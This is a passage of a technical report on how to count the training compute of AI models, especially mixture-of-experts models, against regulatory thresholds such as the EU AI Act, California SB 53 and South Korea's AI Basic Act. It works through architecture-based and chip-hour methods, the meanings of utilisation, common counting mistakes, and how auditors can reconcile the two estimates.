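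The word "integer" also needs a limit, and the practical one is to count only arithmetic on the model's own numbers, whether the chip stores them as integers or in floating point. Chips also use integer arithmetic for supporting tasks, such as working out where a number sits in memory, and 2:4 circuits read a position label for every weight they keep. If those steps counted, a sparse run's total would depend on chip design details that most developers cannot see.

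Neither state has an equivalent of the EU's 30% margin, but California can clarify its definition without waiting for a court case. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider how easily developers can tell in advance whether the law covers them, so recommending a sentence on whether skipped operations count would fit its task.

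### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 imposes safety duties for systems whose cumulative training computation reaches a threshold set by presidential decree. The decree sets it at 10^26 floating-point operations and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how serious its risks are.

The Act gives no formula for the total. Like the EU Act, it refers to computation "used" for training, which again favours counting only the operations performed. Article 32 leaves the Ministry of Science and ICT to set the details of how companies carry out their duties, so a developer close to the threshold should check the ministry's notices and guidance for an accepted method.

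### The training thresholds compared

In this table, "no weighting" means that an operation counts the same whatever its bit length.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Threshold in operations | Rule on precision | Rule on skipped operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Above 10^25 | Floating-point, no weighting | None |
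| European Commission guidelines | Published July 2025, not binding | Above 10^23 for a general-purpose model | Equal count at any floating-point precision | None stated, but the wording favours performed operations |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Above 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Integer or floating-point, no weighting | None |
| ECCN 4E091 | Rescinded November 2026 | At least 10^26 | No longer in force | No longer in force |
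| US Treasury investment rules | Took effect January 2025, replacement ordered | Above 10^23 to notify; above 10^25 prohibited, or 10^24 for biological data | Integer or floating-point, no weighting | None |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 | Integer or floating-point, no weighting | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Integer or floating-point, no weighting | None |
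| South Korea's AI Basic Act and decree | In force since January 2026 | At least 10^26, with further conditions | None in the Act | None in the Act |

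## Counting a mixture-of-experts training run

None of the training thresholds comes with a formula for mixture-of-experts models. The legal wording mostly favours leaving out experts that never ran, and the standard estimate then needs only one change, from total to active parameters. With *A* active parameters and *D* training tokens, training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *A* × *D*

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

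6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

An all-parameter count gives 6.0 × 10^25 operations, 18 times the first figure. The first figure is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, and the second is six times the threshold.

The short formula is enough for a model this far from a threshold. A closer case needs a fuller count:

1. Find the number of active parameters in the developer's technical report. Include the output head, the last layer, which scores every possible next token. Leave out the input embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers.
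2. Find the number of tokens the model processed in all phases of pre-training, the long first stage on general text. Text that the developer used twice counts twice.
3. Multiply the two numbers together and then by six.
4. Add the part of attention that multiplies numbers other than parameters.
5. Add any modules that run during training but are missing from the published parameter count.
6. Add the later training stages, including the forward passes in which the model writes text for its own training.
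7. Add the compute behind any existing weights the developer started from.

### Why unused experts add nothing

DeepSeek-V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers. In each layer, the router chooses 8 of 256 experts to run on each token. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025).

If the router spreads the work evenly, each expert processes 8 of every 256 tokens, or about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion. Adding up the training of all 256 experts in one layer gives

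256 × 6 × 4.4 × 10^7 × 4.6 × 10^11 ≈ 3.1 × 10^22

Eight experts that each processed every token would take the same number of operations. Doubling the number of experts would halve the tokens each one receives, so the number of experts multiplied by the tokens per expert would stay the same.

Suppose DeepSeek had put 384 experts in each layer and still run 8 per token. The model would have about 998 billion parameters, and its all-parameter count would rise by 49%. The only extra work per token would be scoring the new experts, which takes 7,168 router weights each and would raise the active-parameter count by about 0.15%.

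*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Moonshot AI model similar in design to DeepSeek-V3, but with 384 experts per layer instead of 256. It has 54% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but 13% fewer active ones, partly because Moonshot halved the number of attention heads, the parallel units that each compare tokens differently. In smaller experiments, the developers varied the total number of experts while keeping 8 active, and treated the number of operations as constant.

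One small part of the work does grow with the number of idle experts, because the training software adjusts every weight in the model after each batch. Kimi K2's optimizer, the procedure that makes these adjustments, runs several rounds of matrix multiplication on each weight matrix. With the usual five rounds, that takes very roughly 47,000 operations per weight. But each batch holds 67 million tokens, so the adjustments add only about 0.4% to the run's operation count.

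### Kimi K2 and the open models of 2026

Kimi K2 has 32.6 billion active parameters out of 1.04 trillion, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Counting only active parameters gives 3.0 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than for DeepSeek-V3, although Kimi K2 has more total parameters. Including all parameters raises the total to 9.7 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

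The 15.5 trillion tokens may not be all of pre-training. They consist of 10 trillion at a constant learning rate and 5.5 trillion at a falling one. *Kimi K2* then describes training on 400 billion tokens in texts of ordinary length and 60 billion in longer texts. If these are not already included in the 15.5 trillion, they raise the total by 3%.

Kimi K3's training operations are harder to count. Kimi (2026) announced the model in July as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) called it the largest release with downloadable weights at that point. Kimi's model card lists 104 billion active parameters. But Moonshot did not disclose the number of training tokens, the number of chips or the chip-hours, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese news article on how Moonshot trained the model. Outsiders can therefore only estimate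 how many tokens the model would need to reach a given threshold. It would reach 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Kimi K2's pre-training total.

DeepSeek did publish both numbers for its 2026 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the large V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. The table also includes A.X K2, a Korean model close to DeepSeek-V3 in size, with figures from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

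| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Active-parameter count | All-parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
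| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

All five models are below the EU threshold on the active-parameter count and above it on the all-parameter count. Only V4-Pro is close to the threshold on the active-parameter count, at 3% below, so the corrections matter for this model.

### How much each detail changes the count

Most of the corrections can be calculated from DeepSeek-V3's layer sizes. The percentages below are relative to a count based on the 36.6 billion active parameters in the model's layers and output head.

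| Detail | Effect on DeepSeek-V3's count |
|---|---|
| Leaving out the router | −0.3% |
| Leaving out the shared experts | −7% |
| Counting the input embedding | +2.5% |
| Leaving out the output head | −2.5% |
| Adding attention between tokens | +14% |
| Adding the extra prediction module | +4% |
| Padding the experts' batches by a quarter (hypothetical) | +14% |
| Dropping 5% of the tokens sent to experts (hypothetical) | −3% |

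The router is small because it needs only one list of weights per expert. Abnar and colleagues assume 14 operations per router weight, and using that figure instead of six adds another 0.4%.

A shared expert runs on every token without being chosen. DeepSeek-V3 has one in each mixture-of-experts layer, and together they hold about 2.6 billion parameters. Published active parameter counts normally include them, so the 7% error from omitting them arises mainly when someone recalculates the count from the number of chosen experts.

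In DeepSeek-V3, the input embedding and the output head have about 0.93 billion parameters each, but only the head requires arithmetic, because embedding a token means looking up one row of a table. Both affect the count more in small models. In a model with 3 billion active parameters, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and layers 2,500 numbers wide, the output head would make up more than 10% of the active parameters.

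Attention is the largest correction that applies to every model. For each pair of tokens it compares, each of DeepSeek-V3's 128 heads multiplies lists of 192 numbers to get a relevance score and then uses the score to weight a list of 128 numbers. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a token has about 2,048 earlier ones to look at on average. Over 61 layers, and with the usual tripling for the backward pass, the operations per token are

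3 × 2 × 128 × 2,048 × (192 + 128) × 61 ≈ 3.1 × 10^10

The parameters account for about 2.2 × 10^11 operations per token, and attention adds about 14% if each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Some formulas use the full 4,096 tokens, as if each token could also attend to later ones, which doubles the addition to 28%. Efficient software skips most of those extra operations, so the lower figure is closer to the number performed. Some developers also prevent tokens from attending to unrelated documents in the same training sequence, as DeepSeek did for V4, which reduces the number further.

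The correction grows with the length of the text. *Kimi K2* reports that with 128,000 tokens of context, going from 64 attention heads to 128 would increase the operations needed to run the model by 83%. Active parameters can even rank two models in the wrong order. At a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27% as many operations per token as the older DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 37 billion active parameters to V4-Pro's 49 billion. (DeepSeek converts those operations to an 8-bit equivalent, which an EU count would not do.)

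The extra prediction module trains DeepSeek-V3 to predict one token further ahead. It adds one layer, which uses about 0.59 billion parameters per token, and runs the 0.93-billion-parameter output head a second time. Users can discard the module after training, so the usual parameter counts of 671 billion in total and 37 billion per token leave it out. Its operations still belong in the training total because they helped update the model's weights.

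Padding and dropped tokens depend on the training software. Some systems give each expert a batch with a fixed number of places. The software fills any empty places with zeros, which the chip still multiplies, and tokens that don't fit skip that expert. The experts the router chooses account for about 56% of DeepSeek-V3's active parameters, so batches a quarter larger than the number of tokens would add about 14% to the operations in the whole run. Newer software usually rounds each batch up only to the next convenient size, which adds perhaps 1% or 2%. DeepSeek reported dropping no tokens when it trained V3.

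The hardware performs multiplications on padding, but they change nothing in the model, so a developer has a good argument for leaving them out of the EU total. The wording of the state laws supports that argument less. Recomputed activations, which only the EU excludes, can affect the count as much as padding. Moonshot recomputed the last of the three matrix multiplications in each of Kimi K2's experts to save memory, which alone would raise a strict count of performed operations by 7% or 8%.

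DeepSeek-V3's total is about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, including attention and the prediction module. The EU threshold is 2.6 times as high, and no plausible correction would raise the total that much.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the 10^25 threshold

V4-Pro is only 3 × 10^23 operations short of 10^25, but rounding in the published figures can't account for the difference. If "49 billion" means anything from 48.5 to 49.5 billion and "33 trillion" anything from 32.5 to 33.5 trillion, the short formula gives between 9.5 × 10^24 and just under 10^25.

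V4-Pro has the same kind of extra prediction module as V3. An average layer uses about 0.8 billion parameters per token and the output head about 0.9 billion, so the module adds roughly 3.5%. That would bring the count to just over 10^25.

Attention adds about 6% to the count for texts of 4,096 tokens, the length at which training began. V4-Pro saves work by compressing earlier tokens. About half of its layers store one entry for every 4 tokens and the rest store one for every 128, and all of them also attend to the latest 128 tokens in full. In a 4,096-token text, a token would attend on average to about 640 entries in the first kind of layer and 144 in the second. The 6% follows from these figures, with 128 heads and 512 numbers per entry. Many short documents would lower it, and the later phases, with texts of up to a million tokens, would raise it.

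The total is about 1.07 × 10^25, so V4-Pro probably passed the EU threshold during pre-training, although the short formula gives 9.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The Commission's 30% margin covers both figures. But nearly all the known omissions make the count too low, so a developer in this position should not treat the lower figure as its best estimate.

DeepSeek's fix for unstable training slightly increases the operation count. When the model's error suddenly jumped, the training software temporarily used an older copy of the weights to choose experts. This requires an extra forward pass, so training takes a third more operations while the fix is active. DeepSeek used it only after such jumps and describes the overall overhead as negligible.

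### Later stages and borrowed weights

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training reinforces those that score well. Fine-tuning takes six operations per active parameter per token. Reinforcement learning takes at least eight for each token used in training, because writing the token takes two and learning from it takes six. Writing an answer that the developer discards still takes two per token.

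About 8.2 trillion of A.X K2's 8.5 trillion training tokens were for pre-training. At six operations per parameter per token, the remaining 0.3 trillion raise the operation count by nearly 4%. The increase is larger if the model generated many of those tokens itself.

After pre-training DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, for fields such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to match them. This model generated the text, and specialists supplied the probabilities it should have given each token. For each token, generating takes two operations per active parameter, training takes six, and each specialist that scores the token adds two. For V4-Pro with one specialist per token, 100 billion tokens would take 4.9 × 10^22 operations, or 0.5% of the pre-training total. If ten specialists scored every token, the total would be 1.4 × 10^23 operations.

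The EU exclusion for training a parent model in distillation seems to cover training the specialists. It is less clear whether their forward passes count, because the specialists score text instead of generating it.

Generating synthetic text for pre-training can be a larger item, and it counts in the EU if the text is private. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a model family unrelated to Kimi K2, reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. A model with 23 billion active parameters would perform 4.6 × 10^23 operations to generate that much text, not counting the operations needed to process its input.

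Some developers build a mixture-of-experts model from a dense one by copying a block of its weights into several experts and continuing the training. The compute used to train the dense model counts once, however many copies the developer makes. Suppose a dense model with 8 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The developer copies its blocks into 8 experts per layer, and the new model, with 13 billion active parameters, trains on another 2 trillion tokens. This adds 1.6 × 10^23 operations, for a total of 6.4 × 10^23. Leaving out the dense model's training would miss three-quarters of that total, while counting it eight times would raise the total to about 4 × 10^24.

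The same rule applies to a new version of an existing mixture-of-experts model. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. By the short formula, this additional training took about 2.9 × 10^24 operations, but the total for Kimi K2.5, including the original training of Kimi K2, is about 6 × 10^24.

### Common mistakes

The most serious mistake is to use total parameters in the dense formula. Dividing a published compute figure by six times the number of training tokens gives the parameter count behind it. For DeepSeek-V3, a figure of 6.0 × 10^25 gives roughly 671 billion, the total parameter count, so whoever calculated it treated every expert as active. A result of 685 billion points to the same mistake, made with the parameter count of the download, which includes 14 billion for the prediction module according to DeepSeek's model card.

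Another error is to estimate active parameters by multiplying the total parameter count by the share of experts that run on each token. This estimate is always too low because attention, the shared experts and the other common parts run on every token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts on each token, and 16/896 of its 2.8 trillion parameters is 50 billion, but the model card gives 104 billion active parameters. For DeepSeek-V3, the same method gives 21 billion instead of 37 billion.

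Model names are also an unreliable guide to the active parameter count, because developers round it. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model called 32B-A3B, where "A3B" suggests 3 billion active parameters, but the model has 3.83 billion. For its 10.5 trillion training tokens, the operation count is 2.4 × 10^23 using the exact figure and 1.9 × 10^23 using the rounded one. The difference is 28% of the lower count, which uses up nearly all of the Commission's margin before any other correction. *K2-Horizon* describes a 36B-A4B model with about a seventh as many active parameters as a dense 32-billion-parameter model, or roughly 4.6 billion.

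Even exact counts of active parameters can differ in which components they include. *KITE* (2026) includes routers and shared experts but excludes the input embedding and the output head, and warns that its parameter counts do not measure the resources used in execution. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026) gives 3.2 billion active parameters out of 31.6 billion for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, excluding embeddings. To count operations, a reader has to check whether "embeddings" includes the output head and, if it does, add the head back.

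Two versions of DeepSeek's *README WEIGHTS* give different active parameter counts for V3. One gives 36.7 billion, including both the embedding and the output head. The other, shown in a proposed edit to the file, gives 36.6 billion, including only the head. The layer sizes add up to 36.6 billion with only the head and 37.6 billion with both, so the second version is right.

The token count needs the same care. DeepSeek describes its V4 training data as "more than 32T" tokens, but V4-Pro processed 33 trillion. LLM-jp-4 was pre-trained in two phases, of 6.3 and 4.2 trillion tokens, so a reader who found only the first would miss 40% of the pre-training tokens. The number of training steps can't replace the token count, because in the first phase the mixture-of-experts version of LLM-jp-4 took half as many steps as the dense version but processed the same number of tokens.

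### How Epoch AI counts these models

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a widely used database of AI models and their training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page tells its researchers to count only the active experts of a mixture-of-experts model, which gives the active-parameter formula. When they have enough detail to count operations, they prefer doing so to estimating from chip time, which usually requires guessing utilisation.

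For a finer count, the page lists the operations in common types of layer. It counts an input embedding as zero operations. Its attention formula uses the full length of the text, so it would give the 28% correction for DeepSeek-V3, not the 14% one.

Epoch AI's other conventions partly match the EU's. Epoch AI counts operations equally at every precision, and its total includes any pretrained model used as a component. But it records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, whereas the EU total includes it. Someone comparing Epoch AI's training figure with the EU threshold may therefore have to add the fine-tuning compute.

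The database is also less precise than a threshold requires. Epoch AI's highest confidence grade, "Confident", means the true value has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of three of the estimate. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, listed at 9.7 × 10^24, that range runs from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. Such an entry can show that a model needs a closer look, but not whether it is above or below 10^25.

Forecasts of how many models a law will cover depend on how operations are counted. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset with an estimated total above 10^26 operations, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Counting all parameters would have put more models above 10^26, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 3.2 × 10^26, even though its training run performed only about a tenth of the operations needed to meet the California and New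 York threshold.

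## Counting from chip-hours

An architecture-based count requires the number of active parameters and training tokens, and many developers publish neither. The European Commission also accepts a count that starts from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*N* is the number of chips, *L* the time they ran, in seconds, *H* the peak rate of one chip and *U* the average utilisation. Developers often publish *N* × *L* as a single figure in chip-hours, and multiplying this by 3,600 gives chip-seconds. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

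Multiplying *H* by *U* gives the rate a chip achieved. An H100 that achieves 494.5 trillion operations per second is running at 50% of its dense 16-bit rate, or 25% of the sparse rate that NVIDIA advertises. Either percentage gives the same count, provided *H* and *U* refer to the same peak. The guidelines do not include this rule, and a developer who combines the 50% with the sparse rate doubles the count.

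### The Commission's Models B and H

The Commission's annex works through eight unnamed models, two of them by chip-hours. Model H is a language model with one billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the count is

370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23

which the Commission gives as 6.5 × 10^23. Model B generates images and took 200,000 hours on A100s. The Commission uses a peak of 300 trillion and again 50% utilisation, which gives 1.08 × 10^23.

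| Model | Chip-hours | Count with the dense rate | Count with the sparse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 200,000 (A100) | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| H | 370,000 (H100) | 6.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^24 |

A developer who reported the sparse figure for Model H would report twice the true total. The true total would be 50% below the reported one, which exceeds the Commission's 30% margin.

Utilisation matters even more for Model B, whose count passes the 10^23 threshold only if utilisation was above about 46%. The Commission assumed 50% instead of measuring it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Over that range, Model H's count runs from 2.6 × 10^23 to 7.9 × 10^23, so a poor guess at utilisation can cause a larger error than using the wrong peak.

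For Model H, 50% may have been a good guess. The Commission does not name the model, but the description fits Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. *Llama3.2 1B Instruct* lists 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens, which gives 6.6 × 10^23 operations under the six-operations formula. If the identification is right, the two methods agree almost exactly.

Someone could easily pick the wrong chip-hours for the same model. NVIDIA published a copy of Meta's model card that gives a total of 916,000 H100 hours for more than one model. Using that total for Model H would multiply its operation count by 2.5.

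Meta also trained its small Llama 3.2 models partly on the scores that two larger models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, gave to possible next tokens, according to NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 3b for Nv IGI SDK*. Scoring all 9 trillion tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model would have taken about 1.3 × 10^24 operations, twice as many as training the small model. At the dense 16-bit rate, 370,000 hours are not enough for both, even at 100% utilisation. Meta must therefore have scored fewer tokens, used a faster number format or recorded the scoring hours elsewhere.

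### Three measures called utilisation

The guidelines describe *U* only as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". Engineers use that phrase for at least three different measurements:

- The share of time a chip is busy. Common monitoring tools report this, and they treat a chip as busy even when it is mostly waiting for data from memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this figure may stay high while the chip does less arithmetic.
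- The share of peak spent on the model's own operations, known as model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. It is the number of tokens processed per second, multiplied by the operations the model needs per token and divided by the combined peak rate of the chips.
- The share of peak spent on everything the chip calculates, including recomputed activations and padding. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a way to estimate this from counters built into the chip, which record how much of the time its matrix circuits are active.

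Suppose 2,000 H100s train a model for 100 days. At their dense 16-bit peak, they could perform 1.7 × 10^25 operations in that time. The chips are busy 95% of the time, and the MFU is 45%. The developer recomputes every activation, so utilization counting recomputation is a third higher, at 60%.

| What *U* measures | *U* | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Time busy | 95% | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| All operations, including recomputation | 60% | 1.03 × 10^25 |
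| The model's own operations | 45% | 7.7 × 10^24 |

Only the last count is below the EU's 10^25 threshold. It is also the right one for the EU total, which can leave out recomputation. Busy time should never go into the formula, since a chip can be busy all day and still perform only a small fraction of the operations it could.

The average also has to cover the same period as *L*. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for pre-training in steady operation but 18% across all the steps the chips executed, because the run was slow for a while after each restart. Applying the 21% to the whole run would overstate the count by about a sixth. The 18% excludes time when the chips executed no steps, so *L* should exclude those hours too. Interruptions do not always lower MFU this much. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures every three hours lowered the MFU of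 Meta's Llama 3 training by only 1%.

Utilisation also changes between training phases. The Beam model's utilisation fell to 13.7% in a later phase with texts of 32,000 tokens. A developer should therefore calculate each phase separately rather than use the 50% figure from the Commission's examples. For Beam's pre-training, assuming 50% would give a count nearly three times too high.

### Why a reported MFU is not independent evidence

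A measured MFU already contains an architecture-based count. If a model processes *D* tokens during the run and needs *c* operations for each, its average MFU is

*U* = (*D* × *c*) ÷ (*N* × *L* × *H*)

Putting this into the chip-hour formula cancels the chips, the time and the peak rate:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U* = *D* × *c*

When *c* is six operations per active parameter, this is the same as the architecture-based formula, so getting the same answer from both methods shows only that the arithmetic is consistent. If the token count is wrong, both answers are wrong by the same factor.

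Erben and colleagues recommend the chip-hour method as the main approach for regulators, partly because it is simple and reveals less about how a company trains its models. The need to check a reported MFU weakens the second argument, because the regulator would need the number of active parameters and the tokens processed per second, which the method was supposed to keep private. The method is independent of these details only if utilisation is measured another way, such as with hardware counters.

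*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* describes a method that uses a counter to measure how much of the time a chip's matrix circuits are active, whatever the number format. At 40% activity, an H100 performs about 396 trillion operations per second in 16-bit work and 792 trillion in 8-bit work. Calculating an operation count therefore also requires a record of the formats used. The counter reading includes padding and leaves out arithmetic done outside the matrix circuits.

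Published MFU figures usually take the dense 16-bit rate as the chip's peak. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows the definition of MFU in Google's 2022 PaLM paper and uses peaks of 312 trillion operations per second for the A100 and 989.4 trillion for the H100. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses 2,250 trillion for NVIDIA's B300, also a dense 16-bit rate. The dense 16-bit rate is therefore a reasonable guess when a developer gives no peak, but it remains uncertain, especially if the model was trained in 8 bits.

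### Utilisation for mixture-of-experts models

For a mixture-of-experts model, the operations per token used to calculate MFU should include only the experts that run. In *MoE-CAP*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) object that the standard definition assumes every parameter takes part. In their simplest example, one expert in three is active, so the standard figure is three times too high. In another, with a shared expert, it is 1.5 times too high. Their replacement counts the chosen experts, the shared experts and the router.

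Some developers already count only active parameters. The Beam figures do, and they also exclude the input embedding. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI hardware and software, uses active parameters too, but substitutes total parameters if the active number is missing. For DeepSeek-V3, that substitution would multiply the MFU by 18. Using that MFU in the chip-hour formula would then give an operation count based on all parameters, even though the method seems to measure what the chips did.

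Hardware counters avoid this problem because an idle expert causes no activity in the circuits.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about V3 to test one method against the other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million hours on H800s, which have the same matrix rates as the H100 at 16 and 8 bits. If the chips had worked at their dense 16-bit peak throughout, they would have performed

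2.788 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.895 × 10^14 ≈ 9.9 × 10^24

operations. The short formula's 3.3 × 10^24 is 33% of that, or 17% of what the chips could have done at their 8-bit peak. Both figures are plausible. The all-parameter count of 6.0 × 10^25 is not, since the chips would have had to run at six times their dense 16-bit peak, or three times their 8-bit peak. The chip-hours alone therefore prove that DeepSeek did not perform that many operations.

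The 33% is slightly too low because the hours include 119,000 for adapting the model to longer texts and 5,000 for later stages, while the 3.3 × 10^24 operations cover only the main pre-training. With the 2.664 million hours DeepSeek gives for pre-training, the result is 35%.

DeepSeek's own figures are higher. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports an MFU of 38.94% when counting only attention to earlier tokens, and 43.73% when counting the full attention calculation, both relative to the 16-bit peak. It also reports that training takes about 250 billion operations per token. This almost exactly matches the total for the active parameters and attention to earlier tokens, excluding the extra prediction module.

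| Operations counted | Pre-training total | Share of dense 16-bit peak | Share of dense 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | 35% | 17% |
| Active parameters and attention | 3.7 × 10^24 | 39% | 19% |
| The same, with the prediction module | 3.8 × 10^24 | 40% | 20% |
| All parameters | 6.0 × 10^25 | 628% | 314% |

The match between the second row and DeepSeek's 38.94% probably doesn't independently confirm the operation count. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly the published total of 2,664,000. That total was probably calculated from a typical training speed, which the MFU also depends on. If so, the chip-hours may leave out interruptions.

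DeepSeek ran most of V3's matrix multiplications in 8 bits but kept attention between tokens, the output head and the router in longer formats, so neither peak fits the training exactly. Judging by the layer sizes, about 85% of the operations were in 8 bits. Chips running that mixture at full speed would average about 1,720 trillion operations per second, and V3's utilisation would be about 22.4%. The count is the same for each peak when paired with its own utilisation, because 39% of 989.5 trillion, 19.5% of 1,979 trillion and 22.4% of 1,720 trillion are all about 385 trillion. Combining the 39% with the 8-bit peak would give 7.4 × 10^24 operations, twice the right answer.

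Busy time would have been just as misleading. In DeepSeek's measurements, a training step took 19.9 seconds, and the chips spent about 2 of those seconds waiting for work from other chips, so a monitoring tool could have shown them as busy nearly 90% of the time.

If DeepSeek had published only the chip-hours, an outsider could not have told whether V3 was above or below the EU threshold. The total would be 2.0 × 10^24 operations at 20% of the 16-bit peak, but 1.2 × 10^25 at 60% of the 8-bit peak.

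### When the two methods disagree

Some disagreement between the two methods is normal. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. They suggest that a regulator could treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That test may be sensible for detecting fraud, but it would miss most counting mistakes, which change the result by a factor of two to four.

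They also suggest reporting the harmonic mean of the two estimates, an average that is closer to the lower one. This can hide a mistake. If a sparse rate has doubled the chip-hour estimate, the harmonic mean is a third too high. The true total is then 25% below the reported one, which is within the Commission's margin, so nobody has a reason to look for the error. It is better to find out why the estimates differ, and the size of the gap is often a clue.

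| Chip-hour count divided by architecture-based count | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Well below 1 (about 0.06 for DeepSeek-V3) | The architecture-based count uses total parameters |
| 1.1 to 1.3 | The formula leaves out attention, or a steady-state utilisation has been applied to a run with interruptions |
| About 1.33 | Utilisation includes full recomputation of activations |
| About 2 | A sparse peak with a dense utilisation, an 8-bit peak with a 16-bit utilisation, or busy time used as utilisation |
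| About 4 | A sparse 8-bit peak with a dense 16-bit utilisation |

A ratio of two has at least three possible causes, so an auditor needs documents to tell them apart:

1. The chip-hours for each training phase, with the chip model and number formats, and a note on whether they include restarts, idle time and abandoned runs. Averages will do. Erben and colleagues point out that hardware in a cluster of 100,000 chips fails about every half hour, which makes logs for individual chips unwieldy.
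2. The peak rate used for *H* and the one used to calculate *U*, each with its number format and labelled as dense or sparse.
3. The formula for operations per token, with the active parameters, the number of tokens and the length of the texts in each phase.
4. Hardware-counter readings from a sample of ordinary training steps, and a list of what the software recomputes.
5. An outside record of the hours, such as a cloud provider's invoices or energy data.

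The AI Act requires developers to document training time and known or estimated energy consumption. The model card that NVIDIA copied rates the H100 at 700 watts, so the chips alone should use at most about 0.7 gigawatt-hours over a million chip-hours. Energy data can reveal missing chip-hours, but not whether a developer used the right peak throughput to convert chip-hours into operations.

If the estimates still differ once they use the same peak and cover the same work, the auditor can calculate the utilisation implied by the architecture-based count. If it exceeds 100% of the dense peak for the fastest format used, the operation count is too high or some chip-hours are missing. A badly run cluster can have utilisation far below 20%, but the developer may also have left out tokens or a whole training phase, so the auditor should ask what else the chips were doing.

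## Counting training in which zeros are skipped

Skipping zeros during training can make the chip-hour and architecture-based counts disagree, but skipping zero weights is still rare. Thangarasa, Gupta and colleagues (2023) wrote in *SPDF* that practitioners had not widely adopted it, and Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) wrote much the same in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* about methods that exploit scattered zeros. The experiments are also small. A typical one trains a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 63 billion tokens, which would take about 5.7 × 10^20 operations in a dense run, or 1/18,000 of the EU's 10^25 threshold. But the developers of the largest models publish little about their training, so outsiders might not know if one of them skipped zeros.

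Attention is the exception, because nearly every language model trains with a mask that hides later tokens, and common software skips most of the masked computation.

### Which calculations shrink

For each weight matrix, training performs three calculations of equal size, which produce the layer's output, the error signal and the corrections to the weights. Zero weights can directly reduce the work in the first two. The third multiplies the layer's input by an error signal and doesn't use the weights.

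If the zeros stay in fixed places and the chip can skip them anywhere, it calculates corrections only for the remaining weights, so all three calculations shrink. NVIDIA's 2:4 circuits can't do this, because they save work only if one of the two matrices being multiplied has the 2:4 pattern. In *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) therefore also set half of each error signal to zero, choosing at random in a way that keeps the corrections right on average.

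The output calculation needs the pattern of zeros along the rows of the weight matrix, and the error-signal calculation needs it along the columns. Hu and colleagues use patterns that meet both requirements. A four-by-four block of weights has 90 such patterns.

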